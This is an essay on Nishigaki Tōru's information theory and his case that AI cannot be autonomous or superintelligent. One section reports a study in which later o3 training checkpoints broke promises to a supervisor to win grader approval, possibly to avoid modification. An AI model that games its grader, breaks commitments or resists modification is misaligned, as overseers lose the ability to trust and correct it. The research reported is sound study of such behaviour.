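# Nishigaki Tōru's critique of the singularity and superintelligence

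## Nishigaki's theory of information, life and machines

Nishigaki Tōru (西垣通, born 1948) is a Japanese information scientist who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will never become an independent mind superior to the human one. He regards the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and goes on improving itself, as a myth. He takes the same view of autonomous superintelligence, a machine that outthinks humanity and sets its own goals. He bases his case more on fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), a general theory of information, than on what current machines can do. According to this theory, living things make themselves and set their own rules, while people build computers and set the rules they follow. His argument about AI depends on how he defines "information" and especially "autonomy", and he had settled both definitions several years before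 his main books on the subject.

Nishigaki came to his theory as an engineer, with a degree in mathematical engineering from the University of Tokyo and a doctorate in engineering. He became a professor at the university's graduate school of information studies. In *情報と心*, a lecture on information and the mind, Nishigaki (2012) described moving from science and engineering to the humanities. His interest in AI research goes back to the 1980s, according to the introduction to Hitachi's interview with him, *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ*. During that decade's AI boom, programmers tried to write down expert knowledge as explicit propositions.

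Nishigaki developed fundamental informatics in his Tokyo laboratory from the early 2000s. The book of that name (*基礎情報学*) appeared in 2004, followed by a sequel in 2008 and a textbook in 2012. Two later books applied the theory to AI, *ビッグデータと人工知能* (Big Data and Artificial Intelligence, 2016) and *AI原論* (2018), whose subtitle translates as "the rule of God and human freedom". The most useful single text on the theory is *基礎情報学の射程* (The Range of Fundamental Informatics), a paper published in his graduate school's journal around 2012. It sets out the whole theory in under thirty pages.

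Nishigaki opens the paper by complaining that even good graduate students of informatics gave him muddled answers when he asked what information is and how to measure it. He asks whether the modern flood of information is a large "amount of information", and whether a reader contradicts herself if she finishes a thick book and says she got little information from it.

Nishigaki traces the confusion to the theory that the engineer Claude Shannon developed in the middle of the twentieth century. Shannon measured the information in a message by its improbability, so that a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. One message out of eight equally likely ones carries three bits, whatever it means to anybody. The formula ignores meaning because engineers do not need to measure it to design telephone lines. *The Relationship between Autopoiesis Theory and Biosemiotics* (Nishida 2011)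 calls Shannon's theory "just a theory of signal transmission" between devices that share a code in advance. Nishigaki acknowledges that Shannon knew he had left out meaning. The trouble began when others applied the theory to human conversation, and people came to imagine meaning as something a sender hands to a receiver. The thick book then seems paradoxical, although it simply has many bits and little significance for this reader.

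### Systems that make themselves

Nishigaki instead starts from significance, which he equates with value for a living thing. He therefore needs an account of what separates living things from machines, and he takes it from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word "autopoiesis" (self-making) in the early 1970s. Hashimoto (2010) quotes their definition in full in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, a paper from Nishigaki's laboratory. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, these components continually regenerate the network that produced them, and they make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists. In a living cell, the standard example, chemical reactions produce enzymes and a membrane. The enzymes keep the reactions running, and the membrane holds the cell together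 and separates it from its surroundings.

The opposite is an allopoietic system, which is made by something else and makes something other than itself. For example, builders construct a car factory, and the factory produces cars. Nishigaki classes all machines, including computers, as allopoietic.

Maturana and Varela themselves used the term "autopoietic machine", which they defined by how a system is organised, without reference to carbon or cells. The statement that computers are allopoietic therefore describes how engineers build computers, and extending it to every possible machine requires a further argument.

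Maturana and Varela concluded from the definition that an autopoietic system is closed and has no inputs or outputs. The closure concerns how the system operates. An outside event can trigger a change, but the system's own structure determines which change occurs, so a cell can take in food and still be closed in this sense. Nishigaki recalls that Maturana arrived at the idea by shining light into pigeons' eyes and finding no clear correlation between the wavelength and the pattern of excitation in the retina. The bird's nervous system seemed to be responding by reference to its own past experience. The finding counts against treating the pigeon as a simple device that turns a given stimulus into a given response. Nishigaki will later need the stronger claim that an outsider could never work out the response, however much they knew about the bird's structure and history, but the finding does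 not show this.

Closure also changes the position of the observer. Norbert Wiener's original cybernetics, now called first-order, studied systems that regulate themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. The engineer observes the system's inputs and outputs from outside and is not part of the model. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster, at the University of Illinois, proposed a second-order cybernetics that includes the observer in the model. Every animal perceives its surroundings in its own way, builds a picture of the world from what it finds significant, and acts on that picture. Nishigaki calls the animal closed because it can never get outside this picture to compare it with the world itself.

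The literary scholar Bruce Clarke and the media theorist Mark Hansen named the family of theories that grew from this step neocybernetics. It includes autopoiesis, the sociology of Niklas Luhmann, and the "radical constructivism" of the psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld, who held that people build their knowledge from their own experience. Nishigaki has considered fundamental informatics a branch of it since 2009. He denies that it amounts to solipsism, arguing that many living observers observe one another and that what they call the real world forms through this mutual observation.

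Japanese followers of Maturana and Varela disagreed about whether the theory should include the observer. Kawamoto Hideo, the philosopher who translated their book, developed a version that concentrates on the system's operation and leaves observation aside. Nishigaki kept the observer, and Hashimoto (2011), in the journal version of *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, sides with him because observing is itself something that organisms do. A drawback of this choice is that if every description belongs to an observer, so does the description of a system as autonomous.

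### Three kinds of information

Nishigaki illustrates his classification with someone who reads a book and emails a friend about it. As she reads, groups of neurons fire, and her memory, the store of meaning she brings to any text, changes slightly. Nishigaki calls this change life information (生命情報). The same book would change another reader's memory differently, because each reader interprets the words using different stored meanings. Her impressions are hers alone and will not recur in quite the same form.

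She also puts some of them into words, at first only in thought. Words are symbols that other people share, and with them life information becomes social information (社会情報). When she types the words into an email, the mail program and the network handle the characters as data, by rules that don't depend on what the characters mean. Nishigaki calls information at this stage mechanical information (機械情報), and Shannon's theory applies only to it. The characters that a scribe copied in antiquity are also mechanical information, so a computer is not essential.

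The three kinds of information are nested. All mechanical information is also social information, and all social information is also life information, so all information is life information. Many readers have instead treated the kinds as separate categories, classing DNA as life information, the mass media as social information and digital data as mechanical information, which Nishigaki calls an elementary misunderstanding. Expressing information in symbols adds something to its original significance without removing it. Detaching the symbols for processing pushes that significance into the background until someone reads the message. Nishigaki explicitly rejects the inference that data on the internet, being mechanical, has no living meaning for people, though he denies that the processing uses that meaning.

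For Nishigaki, meaning arises after an organism acts, in the course of staying alive, and is not a property of symbols that arrives from outside. When an organism's action proves useful, the choice enters its store of meanings, which then guides its next choice. Information also feeds back from one level to another. For example, the words a person finds for a feeling alter the feeling, and a film or poem that reaches her through a machine can move her.

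Nishigaki writes that machines used to mostly reproduce what somebody had already expressed, as in a printed poem or a telephone call, and a human being interpreted the result. Now software transforms and multiplies symbols by the rules of its own domain and presents people with meanings new to them. He gives artificial intelligence and augmented reality as examples, and considers this direct contact between mechanical and life information the most pressing subject for research. Such software is also somewhat hard to fit into the nesting of the kinds of information. Text that a program has composed and nobody has yet read expresses no particular person's experience, so it counts as social information only in the weaker sense that its words come from a human language.

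### Closed minds and the company meeting

If minds are closed, it is hard to see how one person can pass information to another. Maturana and Varela accepted this consequence and dropped the transmission of information from their theory. Nishigaki agrees that, strictly speaking, information is not transmitted, but he thinks that merely denying transmission achieves nothing in a society organised around Shannon's model of communication. He therefore sets out to explain why transmission seems to happen, and calls this apparent transmission "pseudo-transmission".

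Nishigaki's model is the hierarchical autonomous communication system (HACS), a special kind of closed, autopoietic system. Its components are communications, which are events rather than things, and it is always coupled to a human mind that observes and describes it. A person's mind is one such system, in which thoughts give rise to further thoughts. A company is another, in which remarks and decisions give rise to further ones. Theorists usually treat ordinary autopoietic systems as equals, but one HACS can stand above another.

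In a company meeting, each employee is free in principle to think anything, and nobody else has access to those thoughts. If employee A makes a remark relevant to the agenda, B agrees or objects, and somebody records it in the minutes, a communication has succeeded at the level of the company. In Nishigaki's theory, that success is what people mean when they say that A passed information to B. If A had said something irrelevant, B would have ignored it, the exchange would have ended, and transmission would have failed. No meaning travels from one head to the other at any stage, and nobody can check whether B understood exactly what A had in mind. Nishigaki claims only that continuing communication is a necessary condition for some meaning to have got across.

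Nishigaki admits that in some settings communication looks like handing over a parcel. When a quiz-show host tells a contestant the correct answer, the symbols seem to carry their meaning intact from one person to the other. They seem to do so because both people already share a fixed scheme of concepts, often one that an authority has imposed. Schools, bureaucracies and academic experts impose such schemes on a large scale, and in his view an information society presses them on everyone.

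The levels constrain one another unequally. The company expects remarks on the topic, and an employee who keeps missing it will eventually be shut out. Someone watching from the company's position therefore sees a part that performs a function on demand, much like a machine. The employee ordinarily notices no restriction. To him the agenda is part of his surroundings, and within them he thinks what he likes. Over a longer period the employees' remarks also steer the meeting. Hashimoto gives Nishigaki's formal version, in which an observer looks at the two systems alternately. Each must keep running stably as an autonomous system when observed by itself. When the observer attends to the higher system, the lower one must appear to serve it as an allopoietic part under restriction, and when the observer turns to the lower system, that restriction must no longer be visible.

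Nishigaki sees no contradiction in describing the same employee as heteronomous from above and autonomous from within, because the two descriptions come from different points of view.

### Autonomy and heteronomy

In the paper, autonomy (自律性) means that a system determines its own operating rules by reference to itself, so an outside observer cannot strictly predict the results of its operation. A heteronomous system (他律システム) receives its operating rules explicitly from outside, so an observer can in principle predict its output from its input. Nishigaki states that computers and all other machines are heteronomous. He took the broad notion of an autonomous system from Varela, who had introduced it for societies after disagreeing with Maturana over whether autopoiesis extended beyond biology. Autopoietic systems are a subclass of autonomous systems, and HACS are a subclass of autopoietic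 systems.

Nishigaki classes a system as autonomous or heteronomous by the origin of its rules, and unpredictability is supposed to follow from autonomy. A program that baffles its makers is still heteronomous if they supplied its rules, so a failed prediction does not make a system autonomous. In *AI原論* (*AI Genron*) he added a second layer, the meta-rules by which operating rules change. Yamamoto's review of the book condenses the resulting contrast to one between open, heteronomous machines and closed, autonomous organisms.

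That contrast does not fit easily with the example of the company meeting. The employee counted as autonomous because, from his own point of view, the restrictions vanished. Nishigaki does not recognise any such point of view for a computer. Every HACS has a human observer, and Hashimoto stresses that in fundamental informatics an observer "is necessarily a human being". The theory thus excludes a machine's own point of view by definition. Anyone who does not accept that definition will want an independent reason for calling the computer heteronomous from every point of view, and Nishigaki's reason is that somebody else wrote its rules.

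## How to tell whether a machine is autonomous

Nishigaki calls computers heteronomous because somebody else wrote their rules. That was easy to accept when programmers wrote every rule by hand. It is less obvious for a learning program, which changes its own rules as it runs, and in *AI原論* Nishigaki deals with this case by looking one level higher. His test, as Yamamoto reports it, comes down to three questions about any system, in this order:

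1. Who set the operating rules, which turn the system's inputs into outputs?
2. If those rules change, who set the meta-rules by which they change?
3. Can an outside observer know, in principle, what the meta-rules are and how they themselves change?

An autonomous system sets both its own rules and its own meta-rules, and outsiders cannot know how its meta-rules change. An ordinary program does not set its own rules. A learning program arguably does, but it does not set its own meta-rules. Nishigaki thinks that organisms meet all three conditions.

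### A learner with one weight

A very small learning program can show the difference between the levels. It stores one number, the weight *w*, and multiplies each input *x* by it. It then subtracts the result from a target to get the error, and replaces *w* with *w* + 0.5 · error · *x*. Suppose the input and the target are both 1 and *w* starts at 0.2. The first output is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and *w* becomes 0.6. The second output is 0.6, the error is 0.4, and *w* becomes 0.8. The error halves at every step, so *w* approaches 1.

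The same input now produces 0.8 where it first produced 0.2. The operating rule has changed. No programmer typed the new rule, but a programmer did type the update formula, including the 0.5. Anyone who has that formula, the starting weight and the past inputs and targets can calculate *w* at any step. Nishigaki therefore calls the learner heteronomous. *The Range of Fundamental Informatics* defines a learning machine as one whose initial rules and whose rule for changing them both come from outside. Nishigaki grants that predicting the next output of a large learning program is almost impossible in practice. But he says that an observer can, in principle, always reconstruct the program's whole history with enough effort, as programmers do when they debug.

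Nishigaki contrasts this with an organism, whose response depends on its past operations as well as its past inputs. Following von Foerster, he describes the organism's rule as a functional, a function that takes earlier functions as input. The one-weight learner has something like this property too, since the program computes each new weight from the old one. His argument therefore depends mostly on a further claim, that no observer can know the form of an organism's functional.

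The programmer could also add a second formula that shrinks the 0.5 whenever the error changes sign. Nishigaki would then point to the second formula. In any program, the chain of rules ends at one that came from outside. It is harder to say where the chain ends for an organism, which did not choose the genes that give it its ways of learning. Natural selection shaped those genes, but selection is not a designer, and there is no specification for an observer to consult. The case for organisms therefore again depends heavily on the third question.

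### The network that found cats

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a neural network with about a billion connections on ten million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 computers. The training procedure adjusted the connections so that the network could reconstruct each image from its own internal code, with few units active at once. After training, the team found a unit that responded most strongly to cats' faces. Using that unit alone, they could sort test pictures into cats and other things with about 75% accuracy. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored about 65%.

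By Nishigaki's test, the network differs from the one-weight learner only in scale. Nobody told it to look for cats, but the team chose the images, the objective and the update procedure. Many people nonetheless concluded that AI had begun to learn human concepts by itself.

Nishigaki's own reply, as Yamamoto reports it, is that the network had grouped images by their visual patterns, and one of its groups happened to match a category that people already use. He argues that concepts do not come from differences in appearance alone. Japanese supermarkets, for example, label yellowtail by origin, selling farmed fish as *hamachi* and wild fish as *buri*.

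The example shows that a network trained only on pictures lacks something shoppers know, but that is information about fish farming, which a program trained on text can acquire. Today's language models can explain the difference between *hamachi* and *buri*. Nishigaki could answer that they too are only matching patterns, in words, but he would need a different example to show it. The yellowtail example also has little to do with autonomy, since a system could have the concept and still run on somebody else's meta-rules.

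### Whose goals does a trained agent have?

AI companies now build agents from language models. An agent takes a task, plans the steps, uses tools such as a code editor and checks its results. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and an update procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

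Under Nishigaki's test, an AI agent trained on graded tasks is heteronomous. Its developers choose the tasks, the grader and the update procedure, although nobody writes the weights by hand and engineers cannot simply read off from them what the agent will do. With a full record of the starting weights, the data and any random numbers, the developers could in principle replay the training. While people use the agent, its weights normally stay fixed, and it processes any plans or notes it writes for itself through those same weights.

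It doesn't follow that the agent has the goals its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, to find out whether the model was pursuing the intended goal or the grader's approval. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

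To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers didn't state these preferences in a prompt, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

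The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty, so the gap is more informative than either figure alone. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also rose on average. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little.

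The late version largely did what it believed the grader wanted. Its developers had built the training process, so this tendency came from outside in Nishigaki's sense. The researchers could also redirect the model by changing its beliefs, although the same is true of an employee who learns that the boss has new priorities. The developers had not set out to make a model that breaks promises for a better score, but the meta-rules they supplied produced a goal they did not intend. Nishigaki's test identifies who supplied a system's rules, but not what the system is trying to do.

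Højmark and colleagues also leave open why such a model seeks approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or use it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Their measurement doesn't distinguish these cases, so it cannot show whether the model has a further goal.

Nishigaki returned to the subject after chatbots became popular, publishing *AI人類学* (AI Anthropology) in May 2026, with a subtitle that refers to a "super-ethics" for the age of generative AI. According to the publisher's description in the National Diet Library's catalogue, he asks whether the explosive spread of systems such as ChatGPT will make humanity happy. The first part of the book is about doubts over generative AI, and its opening chapter, on the arrival of the "brain-type computer", covers deep learning, large language models and the singularity hypothesis. In *AI原論* he had already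 warned against expecting a computer to have a mind just because its design resembles a brain. The verdict on agents given here applies the definitions in his earlier work and is not quoted from the new book.

### Are organisms unpredictable?

A determinist can object to the third question. If physics is deterministic, the state of a cat's molecules and surroundings fixes what the cat will do next, just as the weight and the input fix the learner's output. The cat is then predictable in principle, so the question no longer distinguishes it from a computer.

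Nishigaki replies that "closed" means unknowable to outsiders. An organism responds from its own store of meanings, and no outsider can fully measure how that store is changing. Living things have habits, so a pet owner can expect the animal to eat its favourite food. But if it refuses one day, the owner can only guess whether it is full, unwell or tired of the taste. Nishigaki points out that the word "program" etymologically means "written beforehand", and a program's responses are prepared in advance for inputs that may arrive at any future time. An organism, by contrast, lives through each moment once and may respond to a new stimulus in a way it never has before.

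In *AI原論* Nishigaki adds an argument adapted from the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux. A probability model assigns chances to outcomes on a list fixed in advance, but on this view time can also bring about laws and events that were on no list. His example is the origin of life. He would also reject the determinist's starting point, because a complete description of the cat's molecules presupposes an observer outside the world, and neocybernetics does not allow for one.

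This defence creates a difficulty for his account of machines. When he says that a large learning program is predictable in principle, he too imagines an ideal observer, one with a perfect record and unlimited patience. If he allows that observer for the computer but not for the cat, he assumes part of the difference he is trying to show. He could make the more modest claim that engineers can copy a program's entire state and run the copy to see what it will do, while nobody can do this with a cat. But that is a difference in what people can copy and record, and it would shrink if scientists learned to copy brains or if a computer's workings depended on physical processes that nobody could record.

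Even a program that takes its random numbers from radioactive decay, and so may be impossible to predict, still runs on its programmers' rules.

### Autonomy and point of view

Under HACS, Nishigaki's model of minds and organisations, machines seem to have another way to qualify as autonomous, because whether an employee counts as autonomous in the model depends on the point of view. The model also does not require a system to have an inner life like a person's. Nishigaki counts a company as autonomous too, and someone could describe a group of language-model agents much as he describes the company, as messages that give rise to more messages.

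Nishigaki could answer that a company's communications draw on its employees' minds, which are already autonomous, whereas the agents' messages come from programs that follow rules supplied by others. Yamamoto uses the term "pseudo-autonomy" for AI in a network where people can't easily tell whether they are dealing with a person or a program. The term is reasonable if a system's autonomy depends on where its rules come from. But then point of view doesn't decide whether the system is autonomous, and the HACS model adds nothing to the case against machine autonomy beyond what the first two questions supplied.

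Mark Hansen, one of the two scholars who named neocybernetics, looked for autonomy in combinations of people and machines, which he calls system-environment hybrids. Software agents in these hybrids do part of a person's thinking and acting, sometimes without the person noticing. A hybrid is closed only provisionally, for as long as its members work together. Hansen hopes that such hybrids can take people beyond their biological limits while leaving them ethically responsible.

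Nishigaki finds Hansen's model similar to his own, since both place heteronomous machines inside an autonomous whole. However, he finds Hansen's definition of closure vague and the links between the levels unexplained. Hansen defines closure as a system being less complex inside than its surroundings are. Nishigaki thinks this misses the main point, that a living thing interprets the world through its own experience. He also doubts that a hybrid would choose its technology on ethical grounds, because economic efficiency drives the replacement of human activity. His own example is an accountant who, with practice, absorbs a pocket calculator into a bodily routine, although the calculator itself remains heteronomous.

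### Other ways to draw the line

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches much the same conclusion as Nishigaki but relies less on the observer. Jaeger argues that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, because it continually makes itself. An algorithm's goals come from the people who build it, even a goal as general as completing text. Jaeger also holds that organisms are unpredictable even in principle, because they construct the constraints that channel their own chemistry. A program can surprise its makers if they can learn the result only by running every step, but its instructions and computing environment remain as somebody defined them.

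The most useful addition is a physical difference between computers and cells. Engineers keep software and hardware apart so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that the cell needs to read and copy those genes, so the "software" helps to produce the "hardware" that runs it. This difference answers the point about natural selection better than asking who set the rules. Selection may have given the cell its drive to survive, but the cell still builds itself, and a language model does not. Jaeger concedes that some programs can simulate self-production, including programs that redefine their own rules. He expects such simulations to remain incomplete, and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

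Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, argue that a program can already be autopoietic. In their system, Minary, several "perspectives" respond to a shared signal, each with its own fixed competences. A table of corrections records how each one tends to differ from the group. In one example, three perspectives give average responses of 0.133, 0.033 and −0.067. The group average is 0.033, so the differences that drive learning are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. If the signal rises by 0.1, all three responses rise by 0.1 and the differences stay the same. Because the signal cancels out of the learning step, Connor and Defant conclude that the system produces its table of corrections entirely from within.

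That is a kind of closure, but Minary fails Nishigaki's second question, as the one-weight learner does. Minary's designers chose the update formula and the step size, and in the basic model the competences are fixed too. Connor and Defant prove that the table settles into a single long-run distribution and give a formula for its average values, so outsiders can know a good deal about its future. They anticipate the objection that updating numbers is unlike making proteins. They reply that the components in computing are states, and that requiring a program to produce its own code or hardware would rule out computational autopoiesis by definition. Nishigaki would presumably accept that result, since he classes every computer as allopoietic.

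In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) criticize computational theories of the mind more broadly. They reject the view that running the right program is enough to produce a conscious mind. They argue that the physical facts do not determine what a device is computing, because an observer has to decide where the device begins and ends, which of its physical states to count, and what those states stand for.

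They write about consciousness, so they do not directly test Nishigaki's claim about autonomy. Their argument supports his insistence on the observer, but it also gives reason to doubt that a computer's rules are simply a fact about the machine. They tie consciousness to physical processes that organise and sustain themselves as metabolism does, and they leave open the possibility of an artificial system with such processes. Nishigaki, however, says that all machines are heteronomous. To defend this, he would need a reason that also covers a device built to maintain its own body.

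Engineers often use "autonomy" in a less demanding sense. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, describes it in terms of self-regulation and does not require a machine to have a metabolism. The machine must track its internal condition, keep that condition within bounds when something disturbs it, adjust its learning or decisions to its uncertainty, and change its subgoals when its condition deteriorates. Engineers can measure all four abilities. One way to build such a machine is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever an internal variable leaves its safe range. If a robot gains 5 points for delivering a parcel but loses 8 for letting its battery run too low, it scores higher by recharging first.

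By this standard, autonomy is a matter of degree, and a robot can have a fair amount of it. Under Nishigaki's test, the same robot is heteronomous because a designer chose the safe range and the size of the penalty. Candia-Rivera agrees that designers impose the objectives of today's embodied AI. But to find out whether the robot can keep itself running through a power cut, an engineer would rely on these measurements and would not need to know who wrote its rules.

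## How to judge whether superintelligence requires autonomy

Suppose Nishigaki is right that every computer is heteronomous. He still needs an argument that no computer will surpass human intelligence, and he gives one in chapters 2 to 4 of *AI原論*. Reconstructed from Yamamoto's review, it runs as follows:

1. The superior intelligence that singularity believers expect would reach absolute knowledge (絶対知), meaning universal truth that does not depend on any observer.
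2. A copy of a human brain would be as imperfect as the original.
3. People describe how a network of specialised AIs operates, so nothing guarantees that it will reach absolute knowledge.
4. A machine works from past data and a fixed set of possibilities, whereas a living thing can respond to something wholly new.
5. No other kind of machine is a serious candidate.
6. Therefore no machine will have the superior intelligence that believers expect.

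Yamamoto does not report premise 5, but the conclusion needs something like it. Premises 3 and 4 depend on heteronomy, since Nishigaki attributes both limits to people supplying a machine's rules.

### Copying an imperfect brain

Premise 2 is aimed at Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicted in 2005 that the singularity would arrive around 2045. Kurzweil expects engineers to reverse-engineer the brain and eventually upload human minds to computers. Nishigaki thinks that AI researchers have never settled whether to imitate human intelligence or to build something that finds universal truth. He accuses Kurzweil of imitating human intelligence while promising something that finds universal truth. He also doubts that copying the brain would copy the mind. In his view, the brain seems to produce the mind only when viewed from outside, and neuroscience describes just one side of it.

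The point about copies is partly right, and some people who take the singularity seriously accept it. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in 2010 that, past a certain point, better brain emulation gives a more faithful copy, not a more intelligent one. But a copy can outperform its original without being wiser. If engineers could run a thousand copies of one researcher at ten times normal speed, they would get 10,000 researcher-years of work every year. They could also modify the copies and keep the changes that helped.

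None of this would produce absolute knowledge. Kurzweil's position is contradictory only if surpassing human knowledge means escaping the limits that apply to every observer, which it need not. For example, an astronomer with a telescope knows more about the sky than one without, but still has the limits of an observer.

### A network that people describe

The cloud AI network, in which many specialised AIs exchange information online, is a more modest candidate. According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki thinks it may one day come closest to "strong AI", a machine with a humanlike mind. He still denies that it would surpass people, because people describe how it operates.

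That could mean that people write the network's programs, or that they are the observers who say what it is doing. Both are true in Nishigaki's theory, but neither limits how well the network can perform. Engineers can describe a crane completely, and it still lifts more than they can. The premise is also weaker than the conclusion. Even if nothing guarantees that the network will reach absolute knowledge, it might still reach it, and it might surpass people without reaching it.

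### Chance and contingency

Nishigaki draws on Meillassoux for the claim about novelty. Since Kant, most philosophers have held that we can know the world only as it relates to a mind, a view Meillassoux calls correlationism. Meillassoux wants to talk about things as they are without us, but he rejects the older assumption that they must be that way for a reason. He argues that the facts are absolute and could have been otherwise.

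Meillassoux then distinguishes chance from contingency. A die roll is unpredictable, but it is a matter of chance because it selects from a complete list of six faces, each with a probability of one in six. Contingency brings about something that was on no list, such as a new law of nature. Such an event has no probability because there is no complete set of possibilities to divide the probability among. The laws may also happen to stay the same for a very long time, which is why science can still work.

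Nishigaki thinks that organisms can respond to contingency, while machines can handle only chance because their programs rely on probability models fitted to past data. He concludes that an AI programmed with algorithms cannot surpass humans in this respect.

Meillassoux's contingency applies to the whole world. If a new law can appear without a reason, it can appear in a data centre as well as in a cell. Nishigaki's main example, the origin of life, shows only that something new happened once, so he needs a separate argument that organisms have a special relationship to contingency.

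Nishigaki also does not rest his case on Meillassoux alone. Meillassoux treats statements about the universe before life existed as facts. Nishigaki considers them scientific hypotheses, part of an account that most scientists currently believe and sometimes correct. He therefore returns to neocybernetics, which keeps the observer in its account of the world. But if contingency is also just a hypothesis, it is a weak basis for saying what machines can never do.

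The premise also confuses being limited to a fixed set of possibilities with being limited to past data. A language model builds text from a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 fragments. Somebody could define that set in advance, yet it includes proofs that nobody has found. A mathematician at a keyboard chooses from a similar set, so this limit excludes very little. It would be much more serious if a model could only repeat or rearrange its training data. Mathematics is a good place to test that claim because a proof is either valid or not.

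### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, the determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts. The determinant of an *n* × *n* table takes roughly *n*³ steps to calculate, but the fastest known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. For *n* = 50, the determinant takes roughly 125,000 steps and the permanent about a million billion.

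Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that at least exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3)) steps are needed, for some constant *c*. This is enough to prove the conjecture because *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* · log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*.

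The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs begin with a difficult "compression" step and end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Given the sequences 010, 110 and 001, for example, one can flip the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second and the third digit of the third. The result, 100, differs from all three. It is still a sequence of zeros and ones, so Meillassoux would not count it as contingency, but it shows that a mechanical rule can produce something missing from the list it was given.

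The proof of VP ≠ VNP was not in any training data, but the technique used to complete it was. Many proofs by human mathematicians are also new but completed with a known technique.

OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is similar. Since 1965 the standard method had taken about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the AI proof that the true minimum, in the standard theoretical model, is about *N* times the square root of log *N*. The new method processes many inputs together, uses a polynomial to predict almost every position in the result, and then corrects the few positions where the prediction is known to fail. The practical gain is small. With a million samples, the logarithmic factor falls from roughly 20 to 4.5, which reduces the number of operations by at most a factor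 of four or five before other overhead. But earlier improvements had reduced the number of operations only by a constant factor or a tiny power of the logarithm.

Some other results contradicted what experts expected. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, meaning that two *n*-by-*n* tables could be multiplied in roughly *n*² steps. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Most experts also believed that multiplying two *n*-digit binary numbers took at least *n* log *n* steps, until OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs slightly fewer. A system that could only return the prevailing opinion in its training data would have agreed with the experts. But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, points out that the new algorithm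 builds directly on one that he and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021.

These results refute the claim that machines can only rearrange what people already know, at least in mathematics. They do not refute Nishigaki's claim about contingency, because a theorem follows from axioms fixed beforehand. Nor do they show that the systems are autonomous, since people posed the problems and developers designed the training. Even where the AI supplied the main ideas, people could decide what to do with them. Aaronson cites three computer scientists who published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, then checked and simplified the argument themselves.

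### Superintelligence as performance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers requires it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both definitions concern what a system can do. They don't require it to be alive, set its own rules or possess absolute knowledge, so heteronomy does not rule out superintelligence in either sense. For example, a chess program can beat the world champion while following rules that people gave it.

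Self-improvement doesn't require autonomy either. Developers could instruct a program to design a better successor and pass on the same instruction. Every generation would get its rules from outside, so each would be heteronomous by Nishigaki's test, yet each could outperform the one before.

AI agents already do part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Estimated success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026)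 reports that the company still describes humans as "central to AI development".

The figures are relevant to Nishigaki's picture of a network run by people, because they show people doing less of the work of running it. They do not show that the agents decide the purpose of the research. The agents are also well short of a self-sustaining cycle, since they failed or needed help on more than half of even the shorter tasks.

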